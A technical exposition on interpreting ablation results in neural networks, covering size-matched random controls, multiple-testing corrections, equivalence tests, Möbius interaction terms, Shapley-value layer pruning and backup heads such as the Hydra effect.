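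### Comparisons with no change and with random changes

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) asked both questions about MambaVision-T, an image classification network. Some of its layers contain attention, and others contain Mamba, an alternative that processes a sequence step by step. They applied mean ablation to one attention or Mamba part at a time and measured the network's accuracy on 50,000 images. Ablating an attention part labeled L2B4 did the most damage. It lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, a net decrease of 566 correctly classified images.

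They compared this with no change using McNemar's test, which counts the images whose classification went from right to wrong and those whose classification went from wrong to right. If the ablation did not affect accuracy, the two counts would differ only by chance. For L2B4, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, the p-value, was below $10^{-38}$.

Replacing an output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ adds the vector $\bar{x} - x$ to the stream. To compare this with a random change, they shuffled the vector's coordinates, using the same shuffle for every image, and added the result instead. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the attention part computed. Ten different shuffles lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, slightly more than the real ablation.

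L2B4 affects accuracy, but ablating it does no more damage than other disturbances of that size. The information it writes may still be important, because the ablation may do its damage through deletion and the shuffled vectors through spoofing. Ablating another attention part, L3B3, did much less damage, 0.23 points, but its shuffled controls did only 0.04. A ranking by damage puts L2B4 far above L3B3, although only L3B3's ablation did significantly more damage than its controls.

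To check that their test could detect a difference, Kousar and Zia also ran it on DeiT-Small, an image transformer without Mamba. Seven of its twelve attention parts differed significantly from their controls, and in five of those seven, the real ablation did more damage than the controls.

Random changes to a model usually have some effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction from the stream at all 80 layers of a language model altered 42 of 50 responses in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but left the behavior under study intact. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), adding a random direction to the stream did affect the behavior under study, lowering the share of outputs labeled "social" by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. If it had been compared only with the unaltered model, this direction would have looked meaningful.

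One random control is also too few. In the larger MambaVision-B, three parts seemed to do 0.12 to 0.14 points more damage than a single shuffled control. With ten controls, the differences shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 points.

### From no single effect to no joint effect

A researcher who finds no significant effect for any layer may conclude that the whole group is unimportant. The argument has two premises besides the test results:

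1. No layer in the group has a significant effect alone.
2. A layer without a significant effect has no effect.
3. Layers that have no effect alone have no effect together.
4. Therefore the group has no effect.

Premise 3 fails when the layers' effects are not additive, for example when either of two layers can replace the other. Premise 2 is false even when the effects are additive, so the argument fails in that case too. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out that a non-significant result is a lack of evidence for an effect, and that a real effect can also produce one if it is hard to detect.

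In a hypothetical group of eight layers, removing any one layer raises the loss by 0.004 nats, and removing all eight raises it by exactly the sum, 0.032. The researcher estimates each single effect with a standard error of 0.004, the typical error from testing on a limited amount of text. A conventional test counts an effect as significant only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and each true effect is only one standard error from zero. Each layer therefore has about a 17% chance of passing the test, and if the estimates are close to the true values, none passes.

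The joint effect is detectable only if it is large relative to its own standard error. If the researcher runs the intact and altered models on separate samples of text, most of the error comes from one sample happening to be harder than the other, so the standard error stays at about 0.004 however many layers are missing. The joint effect is then eight standard errors from zero and clearly detectable.

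Researchers usually run both models on the same texts, which removes this source of error. The remaining error comes from differences in the effect between texts, and it usually grows with the number of layers removed. If the eight effects add on every text, removing the group raises the loss by 0.032. If the effects also vary independently between texts, the standard error of the joint effect is $0.004 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 0.011$. The joint effect is then 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is still significant. If the effects are instead perfectly correlated, the standard error is 0.032, and the joint effect is as hard to detect as the single ones.

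*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the rule that a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. In the example, that effect is 0.011 nats, almost three times the single-layer effect of 0.004 nats. Detecting the single-layer effect with the same reliability would take about eight times as much text.

The researcher could also combine the eight single-layer scores in one test. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives*, compare two ways. Dividing each score by its standard error and summing the squares works well when there are many small effects. Using only the largest score works well when a few effects are large and the rest are zero. In the eight-layer example, with independent errors, the sum of squares is significant about 47% of the time and the largest score about 29%.

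Even a significant sum of squares does not identify which layers matter. If every true single-layer effect is zero, no test of single-layer scores can reveal a joint effect, however much text the researcher uses. The researcher can find it only by changing the layers together.

### The smallest possible p-value

To compare a layer with random changes, a researcher can apply $N$ of them and count how many do at least as much damage as the real alteration. If that number is $k$, the p-value is

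$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

Adding 1 counts the real change as one of the draws. If it were no different from the random changes, it would be equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in a ranking by damage. The chance that at most $k$ random changes rank above it would therefore be $(k+1)/(N+1)$.

Many researchers use $k/N$ instead, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of a genetics study with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random permutations for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for the number of tests can remove these false findings.

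With 500 random controls, the correct formula cannot give a p-value below $1/501$, or about 0.0020. That is well below the usual threshold of 0.05, but testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances of a false positive, which the researcher has to correct for. The Holm correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/32$, or about 0.0016. If it passes, the next is compared with $0.05/31$, and so on until one fails. With 500 controls, even the smallest possible p-value fails the first comparison, so no layer can count as significant.

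Since 0.0020 is larger than 0.0016, the smallest p-value always fails and the procedure stops there. No layer can pass, even if removing any of the 32 does far more damage than all 500 of its controls. The design therefore guarantees the result "no layer survived correction" before the experiment begins. A positive result is possible only with at least 639 controls per layer. A single test of all 32 layers together needs no correction for multiple tests, so 500 controls are more than enough.

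A correction can also turn a positive result into a null one in less extreme cases. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering the model in either direction at one strength had an effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, but both p-values were 0.0549 after the Holm correction. The correction protects against false positives but makes real effects easier to miss.

### Showing that an effect is small

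A researcher who wants to claim that a layer's effect is negligible needs an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter, $\delta$, before the experiment. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject effects of $\delta$ or more and one to reject effects of $-\delta$ or less. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

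In the eight-layer example, an estimate of 0.004 nats has a 90% interval from −0.0026 to 0.0106. If $\delta$ is 0.02, every layer passes, and the researcher can fairly call each single effect negligible. But the joint effect is 0.032, which exceeds $\delta$. To keep the joint effect within 0.02, each single effect would have to be within 0.0025, and this stricter limit works only if the effects add.

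Kousar and Zia tested whether real ablations and shuffled controls did equivalent damage to MambaVision-T, counting differences smaller than 0.10 points as equivalent. For single-part ablations, the difference averaged over the twelve attention and Mamba parts had a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points, well within that limit. But ablating all six attention parts together did 20.6 points of damage, compared with 7.8 for the most closely matched shuffled controls, so the equivalence found for single parts did not hold for the group.

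The average can also hide differences between parts. In Swin-T, another image transformer, eight of twelve attention parts differed significantly from their controls, but some differences were positive and others negative, so the average was only 0.07 points. A fixed limit is easier to meet when the ablations do little damage, so Kousar and Zia divided the typical difference by the typical damage. The result was 0.20 in MambaVision-T, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

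Choosing the limit is the hardest part. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest limit that the data would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also reports this limit but interprets it only as ruling out larger effects. If the limit is wider than any reasonable standard for a negligible effect, the result is inconclusive. This reading is safer for a layer too, because any experiment would pass a wide enough limit.

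### The parallel with correlated predictors

The same faulty inference can occur in regression with several predictors. Reed College's *Inference in the Multiple-Regression Model* gives the example of predicting economics grades from math and verbal test scores. A t-test on the math score checks whether the model can drop it while keeping the verbal score. If students who do well on one test usually do well on the other, each score can largely replace the other. Both t-tests may then give non-significant results, even though an F-test of dropping both scores at once gives a clearly significant one.

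For example, suppose both scores have the same true effect, and each would have a t-statistic of 3 if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.95, the standard errors grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 3.2$, so each t-statistic falls to about 0.94, below the required 1.96. The F-statistic for both scores together is about 17.6, above the 3.0 required in a large sample.

A joint test does not always detect an effect that the individual tests missed. *General Linear F Test and Multicollinearity* predicts blood pressure from nine variables, five of which have non-significant t-tests. The text warns that these t-tests alone do not justify dropping all five variables, then runs a joint test, which gives a p-value of 0.32 and makes dropping them reasonable.

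The t-test resembles single-layer ablation because it removes one variable while the others stay in the model. But the t-tests are not significant because there is too little data to separate the two variables' effects, and with enough data both would be significant. More data would not change a single-layer effect that is exactly zero.

### Removing one direction at a layer

An alteration can also produce a null result because it removes too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied a common test that deletes a single direction from the stream after a layer. Jiang trained four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers and Mamba, on three tasks. One task, Parity, was to track whether the number of ones so far in a string was even or odd. The other two were to track a running product of permutations and the depth of nested brackets.

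For each layer, Jiang trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the correct answer from the stream $h$. The probe relies on a direction in the stream, which a unit vector $\hat{w}$ describes. Jiang deleted this direction while the network ran,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w},$$

and measured the loss of accuracy as a percentage of the network's advantage over guessing. The control was to delete 500 random directions at the same layer, one at a time. Because a probe's direction often carries far more of the stream's variation than a random one, Jiang also used 200 random directions that carried about as much.

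The main comparisons covered two tasks, two designs and both kinds of control, which made eight tests. Holm's first threshold was therefore $0.05/8$, or 0.00625, and 500 controls are enough to reach a p-value that low. All eight tests were significant after correction, so the probe's direction mattered more than random ones. Researchers commonly take such a result as evidence that the network needs the information the probe read, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not.

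Jiang rejects both interpretations because the deletion leaves the information in the stream. In 58 of 60 trained networks, a new probe trained on the stream after the deletion was within 2 percentage points of the original probe's accuracy. Suppose the stream contains the answer $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the original probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network could do the task without $y$, because $y$ was available throughout.

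To test that, Jiang deleted the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing or the number of deletions reached a limit. On Parity and the permutation task, deleting one direction had cost at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set cost 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while random sets of the same size cost at most 3.9%. (An appendix gives 19% and 32% for single directions in two of the Parity networks, without explaining the discrepancy, so the contrast on that task may be smaller.)

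The contrast was even larger in Mamba-130M, a pretrained model that Jiang trained further on Parity. Deleting the probe's first direction reduced performance by 0.02%, while deleting about 255 of 768 directions reduced it by 89%, compared with 1.3% for random sets. The first direction carried no more variation than a random one, so the tiny drop from deleting it was uninformative.

These results support the claim that single-direction tests can miss information the network needs. However, many small networks reached the limit of 100 deletions out of 128 dimensions, and on the bracket task, deleting that many random directions was enough to cause a loss of 31 to 64%. The random sets matched the probe sets only in number of directions, so some of the extra damage from deleting the probe sets could come from removing more of the stream's variation.

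Training a new probe after the deletion is a low-compute way to check whether a null result is informative. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar check in a language model. After deletions at layer 24, a probe still recovered the target information with a score of 0.91 to 1.00. Deletions at layer 32 lowered the score to about 0.6, which was still too high to interpret the null result, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

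Only one of Jiang's small networks, a Mamba network trained on Parity, kept its accuracy after a successful deletion. After 23 deletions, a new probe scored 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and the network still solved the task. This is good evidence that the network did not need a linearly readable copy of the answer at that layer, though the answer could still have been present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

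## Interaction terms and the division of credit

If removing either of two layers does no damage but removing both costs 0.5 nats, the whole 0.5 is an interaction between the two. With three or more layers, the joint damage can also include interactions among only some of them. The Möbius transform separates these. For a set $S$ of layers, it defines the interaction term

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, c(T).$$

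The sum runs over every subset $T$ of $S$, including $S$ itself, and $|S|$ is the number of layers in $S$. For one layer, $I(\{i\})$ is just the single-layer score $c(\{i\})$. For two layers,

$$I(\{i,j\}) = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\}),$$

so a positive term means that the pair is super-additive and a negative term means that it is sub-additive. For three layers, with $c_{12}$ short for $c(\{1,2\})$ and so on,

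$$I_{123} = c_{123} - c_{12} - c_{13} - c_{23} + c_1 + c_2 + c_3.$$

Adding up the terms of all the non-empty subsets of $S$ gives the joint damage back:

$$c(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

### Small cases

Suppose two layers hold copies of the same information, either copy is enough for the right answer, and losing the answer counts as a damage of 1. Removing either layer alone causes no damage and removing both causes a damage of 1, so the interaction term is $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$. If the layers instead carry out two successive steps and the answer needs both, removing either or both causes a damage of 1, so the term is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$.

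With three layers, testing every pair may not be enough:

| Case | One layer removed | Two removed | All three removed | Each pair term | Triple term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, any one suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Three steps, all needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Three independent parts | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With three copies, every single-layer score and every pair score is zero, and only removing all three shows that the layers matter. The triple term is +1 both for three copies and for three necessary steps, so its sign alone does not show whether the layers can replace one another.

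Interaction terms can also come entirely from the output measure. In the earlier prompt, the logit difference is 3.56 and three layers each contribute 1.5. These contributions add up, so every interaction term is zero when damage is measured in logits. If damage instead means a wrong answer, it is 1 when all three layers are removed and 0 otherwise, so the triple term is +1, the same as for three copies.

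High-order terms are also hard to measure. The term for $k$ layers adds and subtracts $2^k - 1$ measured effects. If their errors are independent and equally large, the standard error of the term is $\sqrt{2^k - 1}$ times that of a single effect. This factor is 1.7 for a pair, 2.6 for three layers and 32 for ten.

$I$ has the opposite sign to INT, the interaction between a component and its bypass in patching experiments, because $I$ measures the damage from removal, while INT measures what clean information adds to the output. INT was −1 when clean information from either source was enough, and the same redundancy gives $I = +1$.

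### Removing 26 heads or all 144

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the formula for $c(S)$ for sets of components whose outputs come from a corrupted text. The proof substitutes the definition of $I(T)$ into the sum and counts how often each $c(R)$ appears. If $R$ is $S$ without $k$ of its members, $c(R)$ appears once for every set between $R$ and $S$, inclusive. Its sign alternates with the size of that set, so its coefficients add up to $(1-1)^k$, which is 0 unless $k = 0$, and only $c(S)$ remains. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the formula also holds for ablation, for whole layers and for any output measure.

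Their experiment on GPT-2 small shows how large the interactions can be. On 1,000 sentence pairs of the Mary and John kind, they replaced the outputs of a group of heads at every token position with outputs from the corrupted sentence. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than replacing the circuit's 26 heads alone. The same was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs individually.

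If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two units, the interaction between them is −2.52, and

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67,$$

which matches 3.68 up to rounding. The match is no test of the theorem, since the interaction is by definition whatever makes the sum come out right. The informative part is that the interaction is larger than the effect of the 118 heads. With the circuit intact, replacing those heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, and with the circuit already replaced, it raises the difference by 1.08. The same heads help the right answer in one setting and the wrong answer in the other.

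The −2.52 is the net total of the interaction terms of every set that contains at least one head from each group, so it can't identify which heads interact. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured pairs of heads. Four heads in the circuit steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and they rely on nine other heads that help detect the repetition. All 36 pairs of a steering head and a detecting head have negative interaction terms, from −0.004 to −0.503, as we would expect of heads that carry out successive steps.

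A similar dependence can produce a positive term if the later component does harm. Two heads in the circuit promote the wrong name, and they also depend on the steering heads. Replacing one of them, L10H7, raises the logit difference by 1.25, so its damage score is −1.25. After the steering head L8H6 has been replaced, replacing L10H7 raises it by only 0.62. The interaction term is therefore $-0.62 - (-1.25) = +0.63$. All eight pairs of a steering head and a harmful head have positive terms, although neither head stands in for the other. A positive term is therefore evidence of redundancy only if both components help the answer.

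### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive exactly how INT depends on the size of the changes and on the nonlinearity of the later layers. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in a component's output between the clean and corrupted texts, $\delta_B$ the change in what its bypass carries, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the stream at that point into the output measure. If $\Psi$ is smooth, then

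$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\, \lVert\delta_B\rVert\, \max \lVert\nabla^2 \Psi\rVert.$$

$\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four patching runs. The maximum is the strongest curvature of $\Psi$ in any direction at any point of that parallelogram.

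If the stream is a single number starting at 0 and $\Psi(z) = z^2$, moving it by $a$ alone changes the output by $a^2$, and moving it by $b$ alone changes the output by $b^2$. Moving it by $a + b$ changes the output by $a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$, so the interaction is $2ab$, the second derivative (2) times the product of the two changes. If $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant), moving by $a$ has the same effect wherever the stream starts, so the interaction is zero however large the changes are.

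To test how the interaction depends on distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also examined 129 small transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from written programs. Researchers use these transformers to test methods for finding circuits. In 99 of them, the interaction was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without handling the interactions that occur in trained models.

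The same reasoning covers two heads in one layer, since both add to the stream side by side. It does not cover two layers in series. Take the two-layer network from before, write $a = f_1(h_0)$ for what layer 1 adds, and let the output measure be $w \cdot h_2$, which is linear in the final stream. Skipping the layers gives

$$c(\{1\}) = w \cdot \big[a + f_2(h_0 + a) - f_2(h_0)\big], \qquad c(\{2\}) = w \cdot f_2(h_0 + a),$$

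$$c(\{1,2\}) = w \cdot \big[a + f_2(h_0 + a)\big],$$

and therefore

$$I(\{1,2\}) = w \cdot \big[f_2(h_0) - f_2(h_0 + a)\big].$$

The interaction can be nonzero even if layer 2 is linear. With $f_2(z) = Az$, it equals $-w \cdot Aa$. Part of layer 1's contribution reaches the output through layer 2, and skipping either layer removes that part, so the sum of the two single-layer scores includes it twice.

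The interaction term in this network also equals the direct effect of layer 1, $w \cdot a$, minus its total effect, $c(\{1\})$. It is therefore positive if layer 2 compensates for the loss of layer 1, and negative if layer 2 builds on layer 1 to help the answer.

### Components in different layers

Khemais studies the general case, in which other layers may lie between the edited ones. Let $d(S)$ be the sum of the direct contributions that the edited components make in the intact run, and let $S_\ell$ be the edited components in layer $\ell$. In terms of damage, the decomposition is

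$$c(S) - d(S) = \sum_\ell \big[c(S_\ell) - d(S_\ell)\big] + \Big[c(S) - \sum_\ell c(S_\ell)\Big].$$

The left side is the error of a prediction from direct contributions alone. The sum over layers is the part of this error that already appears when each layer is edited on its own. The last bracket compares the effect of the joint edit with the effects of the separate edits, so for two layers it is exactly their interaction term.

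When an edit touches only the last layer's MLP, that layer's own term is zero. For an edit to an earlier layer's MLP, the term is zero only if later layers do not respond to the edit in a way that changes the output, because $d$ leaves their responses out. Khemais states that the term is zero for any layer, without this condition.

In five small transformers trained on a synthetic lookup task, Khemais measured both parts for 18 sets of components that spanned several layers. The per-layer terms had a median size of 0.31 logits and the bracket for the joint edit had a median size of 0.59, but the whole error was only 0.30 because the two parts often cancelled. A small whole error therefore does not show that the interaction between layers is small. In one set of two heads, for example, the per-layer terms had a median size of 3.85 logits, but the whole error was only 0.11.

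For two layers, Khemais also writes the interaction as an integral. Let $H(u, v)$ be the output when the edits to the two layers have strengths $u$ and $v$, from 0 for no edit to 1 for the full edit. Then

$$I(\{1,2\}) = -\iint_{[0,1]^2} H_{uv}\; du\, dv.$$

Here $H_{uv}$ is the mixed second derivative, the rate at which strengthening one edit changes the effect of the other. The minus sign appears because $H$ is the output and $I$ measures damage. The integral is exact, but to get a useful upper limit from it, we need to know how much the layers between the two edits can amplify a change.

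Khemais derived a limit on this amplification for one attention head when one earlier token changes, and found no violations at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. However, the limit was 12 to 111 times larger than the measured response when computed from the actual activations, and typically about 170,000 times larger when computed from the weights alone. A limit for distant layers would multiply such factors layer by layer. Khemais has not tested whether the product would still be informative, but expects it to be loose.

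There is also no known rule for the sign of the interaction. For three sentence pairs, Khemais zeroed one head and one MLP in different layers of the Qwen model, separately and together. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the summed sizes of the single effects. In two cases, the interaction had the same sign as the sum of the single effects. In the third, both single removals did damage but the interaction was −0.117. Three cases can't establish a rule, and the formula gives little reason to expect a simple one, because the sign depends on how the first edit changes the later component's input and how that component responds to that change.

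### The number of subsets

A model with 32 layers has 528 spans of consecutive layers (counting single layers), 496 pairs of layers, and $2^{32}$ subsets, or about 4.3 billion. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, evaluated 8,000 shortened versions of the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, using ten short prompts. At that speed, evaluating all the pairs would take about a minute, and all the subsets about 15 years.

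If every term for three or more layers were zero, the 32 single-layer scores and 496 pair scores would determine all 4.3 billion joint effects. In the case of three copies, this assumption wrongly predicts no damage from removing all three layers, because the pair terms are all zero.

Another approach is to evaluate a sample of subsets and assume that only a few interactions are large. *ProxySPEX* (2025) applies this approach to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history, taking three layers at a time. It divides the variation in the model's performance across subsets into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for a markedly larger share of the variation in deeper layers. Heads in one layer all read the same input, so interactions within a layer must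 arise in the computation after those heads.

A model without interaction terms can be enough to find a few important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) fits only single-head effects to the results of random ablations. It reports that 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B found five heads for mathematics whose removal did about as much harm as removing five heads chosen by ProxySPEX. But ProxySPEX was limited to 500 evaluations in this comparison, a tenth of the number it originally used, and could choose only from 96 heads in three layers. The result supports ignoring interactions when the aim is to find a handful of influential heads, but it does not show that the effects of larger groups add up.

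### Three ways to score a layer

The single-layer score $c(\{i\})$ is a leave-one-out score, because it compares the intact model with a model that lacks only layer $i$. A conditional score measures the further damage from removing layer $i$ when a set $S$ is already missing:

$$c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S).$$

For two layers, the interaction term is the conditional score of one layer, given that the other is missing, minus its leave-one-out score.

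The Shapley value, from Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games in the 1950s, averages the conditional scores over all possible sets. Imagine removing all $n$ layers of a model one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of layer $i$ is the average damage at the moment of its removal:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\, \big[c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S)\big],$$

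where $N$ is the set of all layers. The values add up to $c(N)$, the damage from removing everything. They also have a simple form in interaction terms,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|},$$

so each interaction term is split equally among the layers in its set.

This rule divides all the credit, but the equal split discards the difference between substitutes and complements:

| Case | Leave-one-out score of each layer | Score once the other is missing | Interaction term | Shapley value of each layer |
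|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer suffices | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Both layers needed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Independent halves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Shapley values alone don't distinguish these networks, although removing one layer loses none of the performance in the first, all of it in the second and half of it in the third. If all effects add, the Shapley value equals the leave-one-out score, as *All for 1-Bit* (2026) points out. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies how a robot-control model uses information from different phases of a task, therefore measures pair interactions separately from Shapley values. It averages the interaction between two blocks of information over many choices of which other blocks are present. The interaction is calculated from the gain from adding blocks, so redundant blocks have a negative interaction.

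The best score for pruning depends on how many layers will be removed. Suppose layers 1 and 2 are copies, so removing either one alone has no effect but removing both lowers performance by 1. Removing layer 3 lowers performance by 0.3, whichever other layers are removed. The leave-one-out scores are then 0, 0 and 0.3, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Removing the layer with the lowest leave-one-out score removes a copy and has no effect, while removing the layer with the lowest Shapley value removes layer 3 and lowers performance by 0.3. If two layers are removed, the two with the lowest leave-one-out scores are both copies, and performance falls by 1. The two with the lowest Shapley values are layer 3 and one copy, and performance falls by 0.3, the smallest possible drop for two layers.

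The Shapley value also gives equal weight to each possible number of missing layers, so in a 32-layer model, half of the weight goes to cases where at least 16 other layers are already missing. These cases are of little use to an engineer who plans to remove three layers, and the output of a model missing that many layers may not be worth measuring.

### Shapley values of real layers

In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi estimated Shapley values for three models on six question-answering tasks. They scored attention parts and MLPs separately, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers, had 64 parts. To limit computation, they removed at most four parts at once and considered only runs of neighbouring parts.

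A few early parts had the largest shares. The top three accounted for 29% of the total in Llama 3 8B and 37% in Llama 3 70B. In the smaller model, these were usually the attention part and MLP of the first layer and the MLP of the second. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 29% on average, often to the level of guessing, compared with only 1.6% for one of the other parts.

Zhang and colleagues justify removing at most four parts by arguing that a model with many parts missing only guesses, so further removals change little. Their own numbers make this doubtful for most parts. If the effects add, removing four ordinary parts lowers performance by about 6%, which leaves the model well above guessing. The limit therefore excludes many cases in which further removals could still matter, and the method misses any redundancy that spans more than two whole layers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge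 that their sampling may bias the values. They also hypothesize that the functions of the ordinary parts overlap, but they did not measure interactions.

Ding and colleagues removed many more layers at once. In 32-layer models, they evaluated 8,000 random subsets that kept 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 layers. They then trained a small network to predict a shortened model's performance from the layers it kept, and used its predictions for 80,000 subsets to estimate each layer's average contribution. On new subsets of the same sizes, the predictions explained about 94% of the variance in performance, but this figure could fall to 25% when most of the test subsets kept only 12 to 16 layers. Each layer's estimated contribution is therefore an average over moderate pruning rather than a true Shapley value, though engineers usually care about moderate pruning.

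In one example, single-layer scores choose the wrong pair of layers to remove. Layers 27 and 10 had the lowest scores, and removing both gave a perplexity of 15.454. Removing layers 10 and 11 gave a lower perplexity, 15.428, even though removing layer 11 alone did more damage than removing layer 27 alone. Re-testing every layer after removing layer 27 still led to layer 10, so that procedure also missed the best pair. The difference in perplexity is only 0.026, so the example does not show that the problem is serious for pairs.

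The differences grow with the number of layers removed. For LLaMA-2-7B, Ding and colleagues report these perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| How the method chooses layers | 3 removed | 6 removed | 9 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer perplexity scores | 16.7 | 36.4 | 82.0 | 304.5 |
| New scores after each removal | 14.2 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
| Estimated Shapley values | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |

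Re-scoring and Shapley values both take earlier removals into account, and both do far better than single-layer scores. The advantage of Shapley values over re-scoring is less certain. When Ding and colleagues varied the number of sampled subsets or the calibration text, the perplexity after 12 removals ranged from 38.1 to 61.9. The worst result came from using 100 calibration samples instead of 10, although the larger sample should have made the estimates more reliable. After 12 removals from Llama 3 8B, re-scoring gave lower perplexity than Shapley values on Wikipedia text (126.9 against 304.5) but higher perplexity on two other collections of text.

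Subset size mattered even more. With subsets drawn at random, most of which would keep about half of the layers, the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B after 12 removals was 115.6. This ranking of the layers was based on models much more damaged than the one with 12 removals.

Shapley values can be computed exactly for small models. Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2026), in *TACTICL*, evaluated all 4,096 subsets of the 12 layers of TabPFNv2, a version of the table model TabPFN, on 47 datasets. They tested both deleting layers and replacing each with a small network trained to imitate it. The first layer was by far the most important when layers were deleted. When layers were replaced instead, the first three were among the safest to change, and the last was the most important to keep. The first layer evidently does something essential that a small network can imitate.

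The values also varied widely between datasets, so no single order of removal suited them all. This variation can't come from sampling subsets, because Koshil and colleagues evaluated every subset. However, they used only one split of each dataset into training and test data.

The full set of results also allows a comparison between a step-by-step search and the best possible choice. At each step, the search removed the layer whose loss did the least further damage, which is a conditional score. With replacement, it reached more than 90% of the best possible AUC, a measure of classification accuracy, for up to eight of the 12 layers. That percentage overstates how well the search did, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If the best choice scores 0.90, a search that reaches 90% of it scores 0.81 and has lost over a fifth of the advantage over guessing. With deletion, the search's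 results dropped sharply beyond six layers.

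## Backup components and self-repair

An attention head A may write the right answer to the residual stream, while a later head B writes the same answer only if A's is missing. Removing either head alone then changes nothing, so both score zero, but removing both loses the answer. Researchers call B a backup component and call its response to the loss of A self-repair.

Two other arrangements can also hide A's importance. B may be a permanent copy, which writes the answer whether or not A does, while later layers need it only once. Or B may be an eraser, which cancels part of what A writes and stops when there is nothing to cancel. To separate these cases, an experimenter can remove A while freezing B, which means holding B's output at its value from the intact run. Suppose A adds 1 logit to the right answer, a backup would restore 70% of it, and an eraser would cancel 70% of it. The damage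 in logits is then:

| What B is | A removed | B removed | Both removed | A removed, B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eraser | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Permanent copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Freezing B reveals A's full contribution if B is a backup or an eraser, since both change when A is removed, but it makes no difference if B is a permanent copy. The interaction term is +0.7 for both the backup and the eraser, but removing both A and B does over three times as much damage when B is a backup as when it is an eraser. Self-repair therefore doesn't always mean that removing both components will reveal a large hidden loss.

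### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a language model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters, built to the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They prompted it with 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

The researchers multiplied the output of each attention component and MLP at the last token by the unembedding, holding the scale of the final normalization fixed. This gives the component's direct effect, the number of logits its own output adds to the most likely next token. They then ablated one component by replacing its output with its output from another prompt, repeated this with 15 such prompts, and measured the direct effects of all later components again. The compensation is the sum of the changes in these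 later direct effects.

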